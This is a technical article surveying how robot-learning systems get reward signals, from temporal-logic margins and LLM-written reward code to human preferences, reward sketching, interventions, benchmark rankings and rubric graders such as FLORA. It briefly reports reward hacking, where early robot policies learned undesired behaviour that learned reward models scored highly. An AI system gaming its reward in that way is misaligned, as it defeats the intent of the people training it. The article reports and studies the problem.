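Rules can give more than one bit. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that involve time, such as "always" and "eventually", and in one version, Signal Temporal Logic, each requirement has a satisfaction margin. The margin is positive if the attempt met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size shows by how much. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 m of the table. If it closes at height $d$, the margin is

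$$\rho = 0.25 - d$$

Closing at 0.10 m scores +0.15 and closing at 0.30 m scores −0.05. A policy that fails at 0.30 m can therefore learn that 0.28 m would be better, whereas a predicate would score both as 0.

The margin of an "always" requirement is the lowest value over the attempt, and that of an "eventually" requirement is the highest. For two requirements joined by "and", the lower margin counts. A rule for the nuts could say that at least 15 must eventually be on the plate and that the plate must always stay at least 5 cm from the table's edge:

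$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_t\,(n_t - 15),\ \min_t\,(e_t - 5)\Big)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of nuts on the plate and $e_t$ is the plate's distance from the edge in centimetres, which becomes negative once the plate passes the edge. This rule fails D whenever the plate falls, so it removes the timing problem, at least if the simulation runs long enough to include the fall.

But the ranking that the margin gives can depend on the units. Suppose the plate starts 30 cm from the edge and ends up 20 cm past it in D. The margins are then 5 for A, 2 for B, −15 for C and −25 for D, which happens to match the plate owner's ranking. If the distance is in metres, A and B tie at 0.25, C stays at −15 and D gets −0.25, so D beats C. Someone therefore has to decide how many centimetres should count as much as one nut.

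Existing systems use such rules to monitor robots and to train them. SafeManip checks recorded simulation runs against safety rules and reports when each violation began and how long it lasted. TGPO divides a specification into subgoals and conditions that must always hold, then builds a step-by-step reward from them. Both need the exact state of the scene, so, like success predicates, they are hard to use on real robots.

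### Language models that write reward code

When success is too rare for a single bit to help, engineers often write a shaped reward, a formula that gives credit for getting closer. This is tedious work, and *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave it to GPT-4. The system works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
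2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each candidate.
3. The task's own success measure ranks the resulting policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, along with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Each search repeats the loop five times, and the search runs five times per task, for up to 400 training runs per task. On 24 of 29 simulated tasks, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by human experts.

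One of the paper's examples, for turning an object in a robot hand, ends with this reward:

$$R = 0.5\, r_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\, p_{\text{spin}}$$

The first term rises as the object approaches the target orientation, and the second rises as a fingertip gets closer to the object. The third is meant to penalise spinning too fast, but in the printed code the penalty is $e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$ when the speed $\omega$ is above 0.5, so it is largest just above the threshold and almost disappears at high speed. This may not have harmed training, and anyone who reads the code can spot it quickly, unlike a mistake inside a neural network.

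Eureka still needs a success test for step 3. If the test passes attempt D, the search will favour rewards that produce more attempts like D.

The basic loop was still in use in 2026, with several changes. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate reward in a tree instead of continuing only from the best one. A search algorithm chooses which candidate to develop, and the language model then changes that candidate's structure or weights, borrows parts from other good candidates or tries something different. RF-Agent outperformed Eureka and similar methods across 17 simulated tasks, but each candidate still needs its own training run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds diagnostics to the revision loop to flag common ways such rewards go wrong.

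In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-6 Astra agent designs a reference motion as well as a reward for imitating it. After inspecting the trained policy's behaviour, it revises the motion, the reward or both, with at most three training runs per task. People gave the results an average rating of 3.97, against 2.10 for a Eureka-style method and 3.60 for a version that never revised the motion. Most of the improvement over the Eureka-style method therefore seems to come from having a reference motion rather than from revising it. The tasks were mostly walking and whole-body movement, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for pouring or folding.

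*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that rewrites the robot's control code after each trial. This uses far fewer resources than a training run but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from a lot of practice.

Shaped rewards may also matter less for VLAs than for the policies in Eureka, which started with no skills. SimpleVLA-RL did well without a shaped reward because demonstrations had already taught its policy to succeed occasionally.

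### Force, touch and joint readings

A robot's sensors can measure some things that cameras miss. Joint sensors give the arm's position and speed, a force sensor in the wrist measures pushes and pulls, and touch sensors in the fingers can detect slipping. A rule can use these readings directly. For plugging in a connector, one possible reward is

$$R = g - \lambda \max(0,\ F_{\text{peak}} - F_{\text{limit}})$$

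where $g$ is 1 if the plug makes electrical contact, $F_{\text{peak}}$ is the highest force during the attempt and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. With a limit of 20 newtons and a penalty of 0.05 per newton, a gentle insertion that peaks at 15 newtons scores 1 and a rough one that peaks at 35 scores 0.25.

Adding sensors helps only if they measure the right thing. A wrist sensor could detect that the cup became lighter, which separates attempt C from the other three, but not whether the nuts landed on the plate or the table. A kitchen scale under the plate would detect that, and would also register the fall in attempt D. Putting a scale under every plate is practical in a laboratory or factory, but probably not in a home.

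Recorded motion can also help decide which demonstrations a camera-based policy should learn from. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, present RINSE, which ranks demonstrations by smoothness using the recorded movement of the gripper and whether it was open or closed. One of its two measures, spectral arc length (SAL), splits the gripper's speed over time into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve:

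$$\text{SAL} = -\sum_k \sqrt{(f_k - f_{k-1})^2 + (L_k - L_{k-1})^2}$$

$L_k$ is the logarithm of the strength at frequency $f_k$. Jittery movement has more high-frequency content, which makes the curve longer and the score lower. The other measure, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), is how far the path strays from smooth curves fitted to it between gripper openings and closings.

On a real block-pushing task, a policy trained on all 200 demonstrations succeeded in 68% of 25 trials. A policy trained on the 100 demonstrations that TED ranked highest succeeded in 88%, while policies trained on three random sets of 100 averaged 59%. So motion readings added useful information to a policy that learned from camera images. The experiment doesn't show whether a person or model watching the videos would have chosen equally good demonstrations.

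### Smooth movements can still fail

RINSE assumes that someone has already removed the failed attempts, and this assumption matters. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested both measures on a simulated task with 3,900 machine-generated attempts, of which 18.4% succeeded. A policy trained on the half with the better TED scores succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for one trained on a random half and 89% for one trained only on the 716 successful attempts. In this dataset, a success label was far more useful than either measure of smoothness.

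This appears to be because failed attempts often ended with the gripper hovering in place, which a smooth curve fits very well. Successful attempts included a long reach down to the object, which the curve fits less well. Attempt C has a similar problem, since a robot can tilt a cup too little and still put it down very smoothly.

Bassi also tested SAL on successful demonstrations. It distinguished better from worse human operators with a score of 0.952 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but recording length alone scored 0.957. Among recordings of similar length, SAL's score fell to 0.628, which could be chance. A much simpler measure, average jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), reached 0.896. Shorter demonstrations may well be better training data, which would help explain RINSE's gains with SAL, but then measuring length would work as well.

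This audit has limitations. Bassi had to rebuild TED from its published description, and machine-generated failures may differ from human ones. With a second type of policy, TED still came last, but its disadvantage was no longer statistically clear, and selecting by jerk beat random selection. Smoothness is probably best used to choose among attempts that have already passed a success test, and only after checking that it isn't just measuring how long each attempt took.

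### Checkable rewards in open-ended homes

There is a good case for using a checkable reward whenever one exists, because it gives the same attempt the same score every time, and an engineer can trace a wrong score to a particular line of code and correct it. The learned models that kept raising the reward while nuts spilled have no such line to fix. Reliability matters especially in reinforcement learning, where a policy makes thousands of attempts and may find any behaviour that the reward wrongly favours.

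A checkable rule can still be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that a mistake in a benchmark's predicate affects the ranking of every policy tested on it, yet benchmarks report the predicate's error rate much less often than the policies' success rates. If the engineer who wrote the rule never considered that the plate might fall, the rule would misjudge attempt D every time.

The bigger difficulty is the number of rules a home would need. A factory can spend a week defining a successful insertion because the robot will repeat it a million times. A household robot may have to fold a particular tablecloth only once a month, and what counts as a tidy living room depends on who lives there. Tian and colleagues argue that quality in robotics is often subjective, hard to specify or dependent on small physical effects, such as a napkin tearing as the robot folds it. Someone could write a rule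 against tearing napkins, but they probably wouldn't think of it until they had seen a torn one.

Language models make rules easier to write, and some systems now turn written rubrics into programs, but someone still has to check that the rule fits the task. Code-as-Monitor, which has a model write checks for a running robot, tests that the generated code runs but not that it captures what the task requires. Eureka can test its rewards against a success measure, but a new household task usually has no such measure.

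In homes, rules that apply to many tasks might be more useful than a separate success test for each task. Examples include a limit on force near a person and a rule that nothing should fall off a table. The second rule would catch attempt D without defining a good pour, and a camera can detect a falling plate more easily than it can count nuts. People or learned verifiers could then judge the pour, and the rule would override their score if the plate fell.

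## How do people's comparisons, scores and corrections become training data?

A person can judge how well a robot pours even if nobody has written a rule for it. They can compare two attempts, score a recording of one, or correct the robot by taking over when it is about to make a mistake. People can add comparisons and scores to any footage, including egocentric video, but they can correct a robot only while it is running. People judge only a few attempts, so most methods use those judgements to train a model that judges the rest.

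### Turning choices into scores

A person's choice between two attempts contains no number, so the usual method assumes that each attempt $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, also called its utility, and that people choose more predictably when two scores are further apart. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, write the probability that a person prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$ as

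$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Suppose attempt A, the clean pour, has a utility of 1.2 and attempt B, which spills some nuts, has 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

In practice nobody knows the utilities. A neural network $r_\phi$ estimates them from the recordings, and training minimises

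$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big((2y - 1)\,[r_\phi(i) - r_\phi(j)]\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $i$ and 0 if they preferred $j$. With the utilities above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. Either choice moves the two scores in its own direction, but the surprising choice pushes about 2.7 times as hard.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore have no zero point separating acceptable attempts from unacceptable ones. A comparison between attempts C and D can show that leaving the nuts in the cup is better than knocking the plate off the table, but it can't show that both attempts failed. To identify failures, someone has to add outcome labels or a threshold.

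The size of the gap between two scores depends on how often people choose each option. If everyone always prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the comparisons alone don't show whether A is slightly better or far better.

### From short clips to criteria in words

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons like these to train policies. Their method is a loop:

1. The policy makes some attempts, and people compare pairs of short clips from them.
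2. The comparisons train a reward model with the loss above.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the predicted reward.
4. The new policy makes new attempts, which provide more clips to compare.

The reinforcement learning algorithm in the original work needs many attempts, which is practical in simulation but rarely on a real robot. PEBBLE, from 2021, instead reduced the number of comparisons. According to Wan and colleagues, it pretrains without human feedback and recalculates the rewards of all stored attempts whenever the reward model changes, so that they stay useful.

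A harder problem is that asking which of two clips is better can be confusing, because they may come from different stages of a task. Comparing whole attempts avoids that difficulty, but the attempts can differ in several ways at once. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot moving toast onto a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators can reasonably disagree about which attempt is better overall.

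Their method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), lets annotators name the criteria. A person watches two full attempts, writes down criteria such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, and picks a winner on each. The reward model takes the criterion $l$ as text along with the recording, so it can treat "fast" and "efficient" as similar. Its score for an attempt is a sum over moments:

$$r_\phi(\tau \mid l) = \sum_{i} g_\phi(o_{1:i},\, l)$$

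Here $\tau$ is the attempt and $o_{1:i}$ is everything the robot observed up to moment $i$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each criterion separately.

The policy then learns by imitation from all the recordings, good and bad, with each criterion and the attempt's score on it as extra inputs. At run time, an operator sets the score inputs high. π0.7 uses its human quality labels in a similar way, but FPL's scores come from a learned model and cover several criteria.

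On four real tasks, FPL beat the second-best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per method. The alternatives included learning from a single overall preference and several ways of learning from success labels. When setting a table, the policies that learned from success labels put things in the right places but often dropped the plates.

In simulation, naming separate criteria seems to help most when no recording has everything a person wants. In one task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the demonstrations for that peg were slow and the only fast ones used the left-hand peg. FPL learned to combine the correct peg with speed and achieved a throughput of 1.19, compared with 0.73 for overall preferences. The gap was much smaller when the robot had to put objects in the right containers in the right order. FPL succeeded 84% of the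 time, compared with 79% for a single overall preference with a matching number of comparisons, and with three training runs per method that difference could easily be chance.

This extra detail takes relatively little time to collect, because the annotator watches each pair of videos only once. In the toast task, annotators made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, or about five per pair, using 41 different labels. Each judgement took roughly half as long as a single overall preference, so a pair with five judgements takes about two and a half times as long as a pair with one overall preference.

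The criteria also changed as the robot improved. For folding shorts, the annotator first judged whether each fold happened, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. A fixed list of criteria written at the start might have missed the later ones.

### Drawing progress over a recording

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), people used the recording of an attempt to mark where it went wrong, which a comparison of two whole attempts doesn't directly show. The annotator moves through the video and draws a curve from 0 to 1 for how close the robot is to finishing the task, while the tool shows the matching frame. Values in the green band at the top mean the robot has achieved the goal. Unlike the $t/T$ label, the curve can go down, so it can record a spill.

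Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an attempt were better than others, but they used the scale differently. One person's 0.5 might be another's 0.7. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly on order. For two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ from the same recording, with drawn values $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ r_\psi(x_t) - r_\psi(x_q) + 0.1\big) \quad \text{if } s(x_q) - s(x_t) > 0.2$$

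If the person drew $x_q$ more than 0.2 above $x_t$, the loss is zero only when the model scores $x_q$ at least 0.1 higher than $x_t$. A second term for success, with ten times the weight, pushes the model's score to at least 0.9 for frames drawn above 0.85 and to at most 0.7 for frames drawn below that.

These thresholds make the model less sensitive to disagreements about scale, but they can also hide small mistakes. In the earlier table for attempt B, the person's score dropped from 0.6 to 0.5 when nuts spilled. That drop is smaller than 0.2, so it doesn't affect the ranking loss. The loss still requires the frame one second later, at 0.8, to score above the spill. But the annotator would have to draw a deeper dip for the model to learn that spilling is a step backwards. The final value of 0.9 would also count as a full success.

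Sketching an attempt takes up to three times as long as giving the whole attempt one grade, by a rough estimate. An annotator can label hundreds of frames per minute, and the attempts lasted 20 seconds and contained 200 frames, so a sketch probably takes a minute or less. A single grade takes about as long as watching the attempt. A sketch provides a value for every frame, but neighbouring frames look so alike that 200 values are worth far less than 200 separate judgements.

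The larger saving comes from reusing the sketches. For a task in which the robot stacked a green object on a red one, people sketched 1,201 recordings, or about 20 hours of work at a minute each. The reward model then scored about 38,000 recordings, including attempts at other tasks and random movements. A policy trained on all of these, with no further practice on the robot, succeeded in 60% of trials with familiar objects, and a policy for lifting the green object succeeded in 80%. Policies trained only on recordings of the target task almost always failed. The reward model therefore made recordings collected for other purposes useful for training, even though people had sketched only about 3% of the full set.

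The first reward models needed checking because early policies learned undesired behaviour that the models scored highly, a problem called reward hacking. People sketched rewards for recordings of this behaviour, retrained the model and repeated the cycle two or three times per task.

People can also sketch while the robot practises. In another experiment, a robot learned to insert a USB key from 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches. Its success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

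Cabi and colleagues note that sketching suits tasks where people can reliably compare any two moments, but works less well when speed matters or the movement repeats, as in walking. Someone sketching a walk would have trouble deciding whether the third step is closer to the goal than the second.

### Taking over from the robot

Corrections come from interventions, in which a person takes over partway through an attempt. HG-DAgger, one of the earlier intervention methods, was for driving. It builds on DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner's own actions led to. In HG-DAgger, the driver chooses when to take over, and the corrective actions become new demonstrations for the policy, covering situations that ordinary demonstrations rarely include.

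HIL-SERL uses corrections during reinforcement learning on real robots. An operator takes over when necessary, and the corrective actions are added to the demonstrations in the policy's training data. According to Wan and colleagues, it reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours, but a person has to watch throughout and be ready to take over.

An intervention contains both a correct action and a judgement about the robot, and training can use either one without the other. In an altered version of attempt D, a person rescues the plate:

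| Time | What happens | What it tells a training system |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 s | the robot pours cleanly | nobody objected, so this is probably fine |
| 8–9 s | the arm swings low towards the plate | probably a mistake, which the policy shouldn't copy |
| 9–11 s | the person takes over and lifts the arm clear | the right action in this situation |
| 11–12 s | the robot puts the cup down | nobody objected |
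| End | the nuts are on the plate | a success, but only because the person stepped in |

The person's steering is the more reliable part because it shows an action that worked in a situation the policy had reached, although other actions may also have been good.

The judgement about the robot is less certain. People take time to react, so the mistake may have begun a second or more before the takeover. A cautious operator will also interrupt some attempts that would have succeeded, and nobody finds out which ones. The absence of a takeover is also weak evidence that the robot did well, since the operator may have missed something or decided that a small spill didn't matter.

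If someone labels the whole recording a success and trains on it, the policy gets credit even for the swing that nearly knocked the plate off. Interventions also prevent failures, which leaves fewer complete failures for training a learned verifier.

Existing methods use the two kinds of information differently. HG-DAgger imitates the driver's actions and uses the moments when the driver took over to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so that the trained policy can flag similar situations. HACO, which was tested in simulated driving, trains the policy to avoid relying on further interventions. Sirius, a method for robots already at work, weights each recorded correction by how reliable the robot had been in that situation. RECAP, the training method behind π*0.6, also learns from interventions.

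Watching a robot constantly takes a lot of a person's time, so some methods have the robot ask for help. ThriftyDAgger does so when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, and it keeps the number of requests within a set limit. The person still supplies the right action, but a model's estimate now determines when they are asked, so the timing of a correction is no longer independent evidence that a person saw something wrong.

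### Ranking policies in RoboArena

People's judgements can also rank finished policies without training anything. RoboArena is the best-known example on real robots. Atreya and colleagues set it up on a standard robot-arm platform called DROID, and each comparison works as follows:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without identifying them.
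2. The evaluator arranges a scene, chooses a task and writes an instruction.
3. Both policies attempt the task, one after the other, from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and writes down the reason.

The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. After each one, they also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, making 4,284 attempts in all. Atreya and colleagues averaged all the progress scores to get a reference ranking, then used it to check how well comparisons alone could rank the policies.

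The simplest ranking method is the Bradley-Terry model with one ability $\theta$ per policy instead of one utility per attempt. But this ignores the task. If a task is so easy that every policy can do it, a comparison reveals little about which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that tasks fall into hidden groups of different difficulty. In the version without ties, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

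$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t} \nu_t\; \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big]$$

where $\nu_t$ is the share of tasks in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty and $\psi_{A,t}$ allows policy A to be unusually good or bad at that group. Each term is the probability that A can do the task and B can't. An algorithm estimates all of these values from the comparisons, without anyone labelling the tasks by difficulty.

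Suppose policies A and B have abilities of 1.2 and 0.2 and no special strengths. At a difficulty of 0.7, A succeeds while B fails 39% of the time, and the reverse happens 14% of the time. At a difficulty of −3, both policies nearly always succeed, so those figures fall to 4% and 1%.

This method came closest to the reference ranking. Standard Bradley-Terry was somewhat less accurate, and a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks was less accurate still. The test slightly favours RoboArena because the reference ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, while the conventional evaluation used different tasks. Still, ranking general-purpose policies on hundreds of varied tasks is plausibly more accurate than ranking them on 17.

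RoboArena had since grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 attempts by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a data vendor's catalogue entry. In June, one of RoboArena's maintainers reported evidence of manipulation and changes to protect the benchmark (Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). A blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, explains that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now flags policies with few evaluations.

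Dropping unfinished comparisons that are going badly for a policy would inflate its win rate. Blinding should prevent this, but it may be imperfect because evaluators see the network address of each policy's server. Teams host their own policies, so an evaluator could in principle recognise their own team's policy.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and larger network that hires full-time operators. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, evaluators made 5,699 blinded comparisons of eight systems at 124 sites. Five of the systems were VLAs and three were general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra. As in RoboArena, evaluators record a preference, progress scores and written feedback, but they also rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

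The main RoboColosseum ranking doesn't use the preferences. It estimates each policy's ability $\theta_p$ and each task's difficulty $\beta_t$ from whether attempts succeeded:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t)$$

The human difficulty ratings provide a starting estimate for $\beta_t$. The model lowers its estimate of the difficulty if both policies succeed and raises it if both fail. A preference alone can't show whether both succeeded or both failed. But success rarely helps to compare policies on the hardest tasks, because they succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Almost every comparison on those tasks was between two failures, though a preference could still record which one was less bad.

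To check the rankings, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites in half and ranked the policies in each half. The two rankings matched on the order of about 85% of policy pairs for two of the robots. For the SO-101, a low-cost arm, they matched on 59%, when guessing would give 50%. With all the robots combined, the ranking needed about 1,100 random comparisons to reach 90% agreement with the final ranking, or 400 to 500 when the system chose the most informative pairs. A leaderboard based on a few dozen comparisons per policy is therefore weak evidence of the policies' order, especially near the top.

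### When judges disagree

The split between sites reflects differences in tasks, rooms and robots as well as in judgement, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree about the same attempts. Measuring that requires other evidence, because RoboArena and RoboColosseum have only one evaluator judge each comparison.

| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two annotators choosing between the same attempts (Navasardyan and colleagues) | 88% of 200 pairs |
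| One evaluator's preference and that evaluator's own progress scores (Atreya and colleagues) | 89% of comparisons |
| Policy rankings from two halves of the sites, Franka arm and two-armed robot (Nguyen and colleagues) | about 85% of policy pairs |
| Policy rankings from two halves of the sites, SO-101 (Nguyen and colleagues) | 59% of policy pairs |

In the 11% of RoboArena comparisons where the preference and the scores didn't match, the evaluator either preferred one of two equally scored attempts or preferred the lower-scoring one. Many of these cases look like sensible judgements about differences the progress score didn't capture. In one, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it early and had to pick it up again. In another, both put a cup on the table, but one then kept grabbing at it.

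The 88% figure helps with judging learned verifiers. Suppose each pair of attempts has a right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2 = 0.88$$

This gives $p \approx 0.94$. Even a perfect verifier would match a single annotator only 94% of the time, and one that matched more often would be reproducing some of that person's mistakes. Annotators' errors aren't actually independent, since a retry that one person overlooks is easy for another to overlook too, so their true accuracy could be lower than 94%. The same caution applies to testing learned verifiers against RoboArena's scores, as Tian and colleagues did.

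More judges can correct oversights, but they can't settle a difference in values. Suppose 60% of people prefer a fast pour that spills one nut and 40% prefer a slow, clean one. The Bradley-Terry model treats this difference in taste as noise and fits it with a utility gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of the fast pour. A policy trained to maximise that utility will pour fast every time, including for the 40% who would rather wait.

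Separate criteria help here, because nearly everyone can agree which pour was faster and which was cleaner. FPL keeps those judgements apart, so an operator can set the same policy to favour speed in one kitchen and care in another. Someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for a clean table, and the person who has to clean up any spilled nuts is probably better placed to do that than an annotator.

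## What do rubrics and written reasons add to a score?

The criteria that people name while comparing attempts can also be set in advance as a rubric, a written list of steps or criteria with the scores a grader may give for each. Anyone can then see which parts make up the total, and a written reason can explain a part that looks odd. Rubrics and written reasons both take more work than a single score, and it isn't obvious that either makes the score more accurate.

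### How a rubric produces a number

NVIDIA labels video for its GR00T policies with a set of models that Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLORA*. One of them grades attempts against any rubric the user supplies. A FLORA rubric lists the steps of the task in order, with two to five allowed grades per step, and the highest grades sum to 1. The total is

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j, \qquad y_j \in V_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max V_j = 1$$

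where $V_j$ is the set of allowed grades for step $j$ and $y_j$ is the grade given. The paper's example is cutting an apple in half. Grasping the apple can earn 0, 0.2 or 0.4, while picking up the knife and making the cut can each earn 0, 0.15 or 0.3. A robot that holds the apple and the knife securely but never cuts anything therefore scores 0.7.

An invented rubric for pouring nuts has similar problems:

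| Step | Allowed grades | A: clean pour | B: some spilled | C: nothing comes out | D: plate knocked off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nuts on the plate (none, some, all) | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Nothing spilled | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cup set down | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

B and C tie, although most of B's nuts reached the plate and C moved none. C earns 0.2 for not spilling because nothing left the cup. D gets full marks because no step checks that the result lasts.

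Three conditions repair this. The grader judges the nuts on the plate at the end of the recording, gives points for the last two steps only if some nuts are there, and sets the total to zero if anything fell off the table:

$$R = k\,\big[\,0.2\,g + n + m\,(0.2\,s + 0.2\,c)\,\big]$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the robot grasped the cup, $s$ is 1 if it spilled nothing, and $c$ is 1 if it set the cup down. The grade for nuts on the plate is $n$, and $m$ is 1 if $n$ is above zero. $k$ is 0 if anything fell and 1 otherwise. A now scores 1.0, B 0.6, C 0.2 and D 0, which matches the plate owner's ranking. The first two conditions fit FLORA's format, since they only change the description of a grade. The third is awkward because the format only adds points, so a program would have to apply it after the sum.

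### Rubrics as programs

In a simulator, a program can check such conditions if it remembers what happened earlier. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation*, present EmbodiedStudio, in which a coding agent writes a simulated scene, a task and a rubric program together. At each step the program computes

$$(z_{t+1},\, y_t) = R(T, f_t, z_t)$$

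where $T$ describes the task, $f_t$ is the measured state of the scene, $z_t$ is the program's memory and $y_t$ is its output, including progress and completion. If the task is to store a pen in a drawer, the memory can record that the drawer opened, then that the pen went in, then that the drawer closed. Like the temporal-logic rule for the nuts, such a program can also catch a plate that falls after the pour.

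The study covered 20 tabletop tasks with 65 requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that wrote the programs, also reviewed them and judged that they attempted 96% of the requirements and implemented 92% correctly. Two earlier systems, RoboGen and RoboLab, attempted about 94% each but implemented only 63% and 57% correctly. A rubric can therefore include nearly every requirement and still measure many of them wrongly.

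A test against simulated physics gives stronger evidence than a review by the same model. Zhao and Yang replayed 120 recorded sequences, which measured contacts and positions showed to be 40 successes and 80 failures. The programs gave a verdict on 79 of the failures and accepted none, although with so few cases the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 4%. They also rejected 14 of the 40 successes. Seven of those rejections came from strict limits on leftover movement, so a mug still swinging slightly on its hook could count as a failure. Four came from rules that required a tool to touch every piece directly, although one piece can push another into a dustpan.

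For reinforcement learning, rejecting a success is probably safer than accepting a failure, because the policy misses some rewards but isn't rewarded for failing. The correct answers came from physics, so the study doesn't measure whether people would agree with the scores.

### How FLORA grades real footage

Outside a simulator, a person or a model usually has to grade the video. FLORA's reward model, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, can return three kinds of judgement, depending on the prompt:

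- An outcome score from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success), with or without a short reason.
- A label for every half second: normal, suboptimal or failure. A suboptimal action is clumsy or hesitant but recoverable. A failure is a major error, an unsafe event or the loss of any chance to finish. The model adds a reason for each bad stretch.
- A grade for each step of a rubric, after some written reasoning.

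The outcome score can also be a fraction. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the scores 4 and 5, the average is 4.5, which becomes 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The half-second labels use hindsight, so later frames can show that a grasp was bad, but a later recovery doesn't improve the label for the mistake. In attempt D, the pour should still be labelled normal, and the swing that knocks the plate off should be labelled a failure. The labels are meant for recordings because a running robot doesn't yet have the later frames.

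FLORA's training data combines public, licensed and in-house recordings. For the half-second labels, annotators watched two-armed robots and listed each action with its start, end and outcome. They also had to describe the visible problem in every suboptimal or failed action. Leng and colleagues removed words such as "failure" and "retry" from the task descriptions so that the model could not read the answer there.

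These judgements come from robot recordings. For egocentric video of people, FLORA provides captions with start and end times, which describe the intended action whether or not it succeeded. An annotator could apply the nuts rubric to head-camera footage, because the rubric mentions only the cup, the nuts and the plate. This might be a cheap way to add judgements to egocentric video, though a model that learned to grade robots may not grade people as well.

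### FLORA's accuracy and cost

No model came first on every test. In the table, lower is better for the two errors and higher is better for the other measures.

| Test | FLORA | GPT-6 Astra | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score, average error on the 1–5 scale (2,831 attempts) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.67 (RoboReward) |
| Ranking attempts by quality, where 1 is a perfect match (567 attempts) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.66 (Robometer) |
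| Share of failure moments found (300 moments) | 53.3% | 0% | 11.7% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Rubric grades, error when full marks are 1 (40 recordings) | 0.065 | 0.036 | 0.084 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

FLORA scored outcomes more accurately overall because it did better on partly completed tasks. GPT-6 Astra was at least as accurate on complete failures and complete successes. GPT-6 Astra also graded rubrics better, even though it gave only one answer while FLORA chose the most typical of nine.

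FLORA found 53.3% of the failure moments, a large improvement, but it also labelled about 11% of normal moments as failures. The test had 300 failure moments and 3,942 normal ones, so FLORA found about 160 real failures and raised about 430 false alarms. At most 27% of its failure labels were therefore right, and the share would be lower if it also labelled any suboptimal moments as failures. These labels could help choose which moments a person should check, but they would be a poor basis for deleting data automatically.

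GPT-6 Astra also flagged many of the bad moments. It scored 44.8 out of 100, compared with 47.7 for FLORA, on a measure that appears to count suboptimal and failed actions together. The models differed mainly in how they rated severity, as GPT-6 Astra never correctly labelled a moment as a failure. FLORA may have had an advantage here because the benchmark was NVIDIA's own and FLORA's training labels probably followed similar guidelines.

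FLORA also scored 98.9 and 99.6 out of 100 on tests of whether scores rise in time order, but a clock would score 100.

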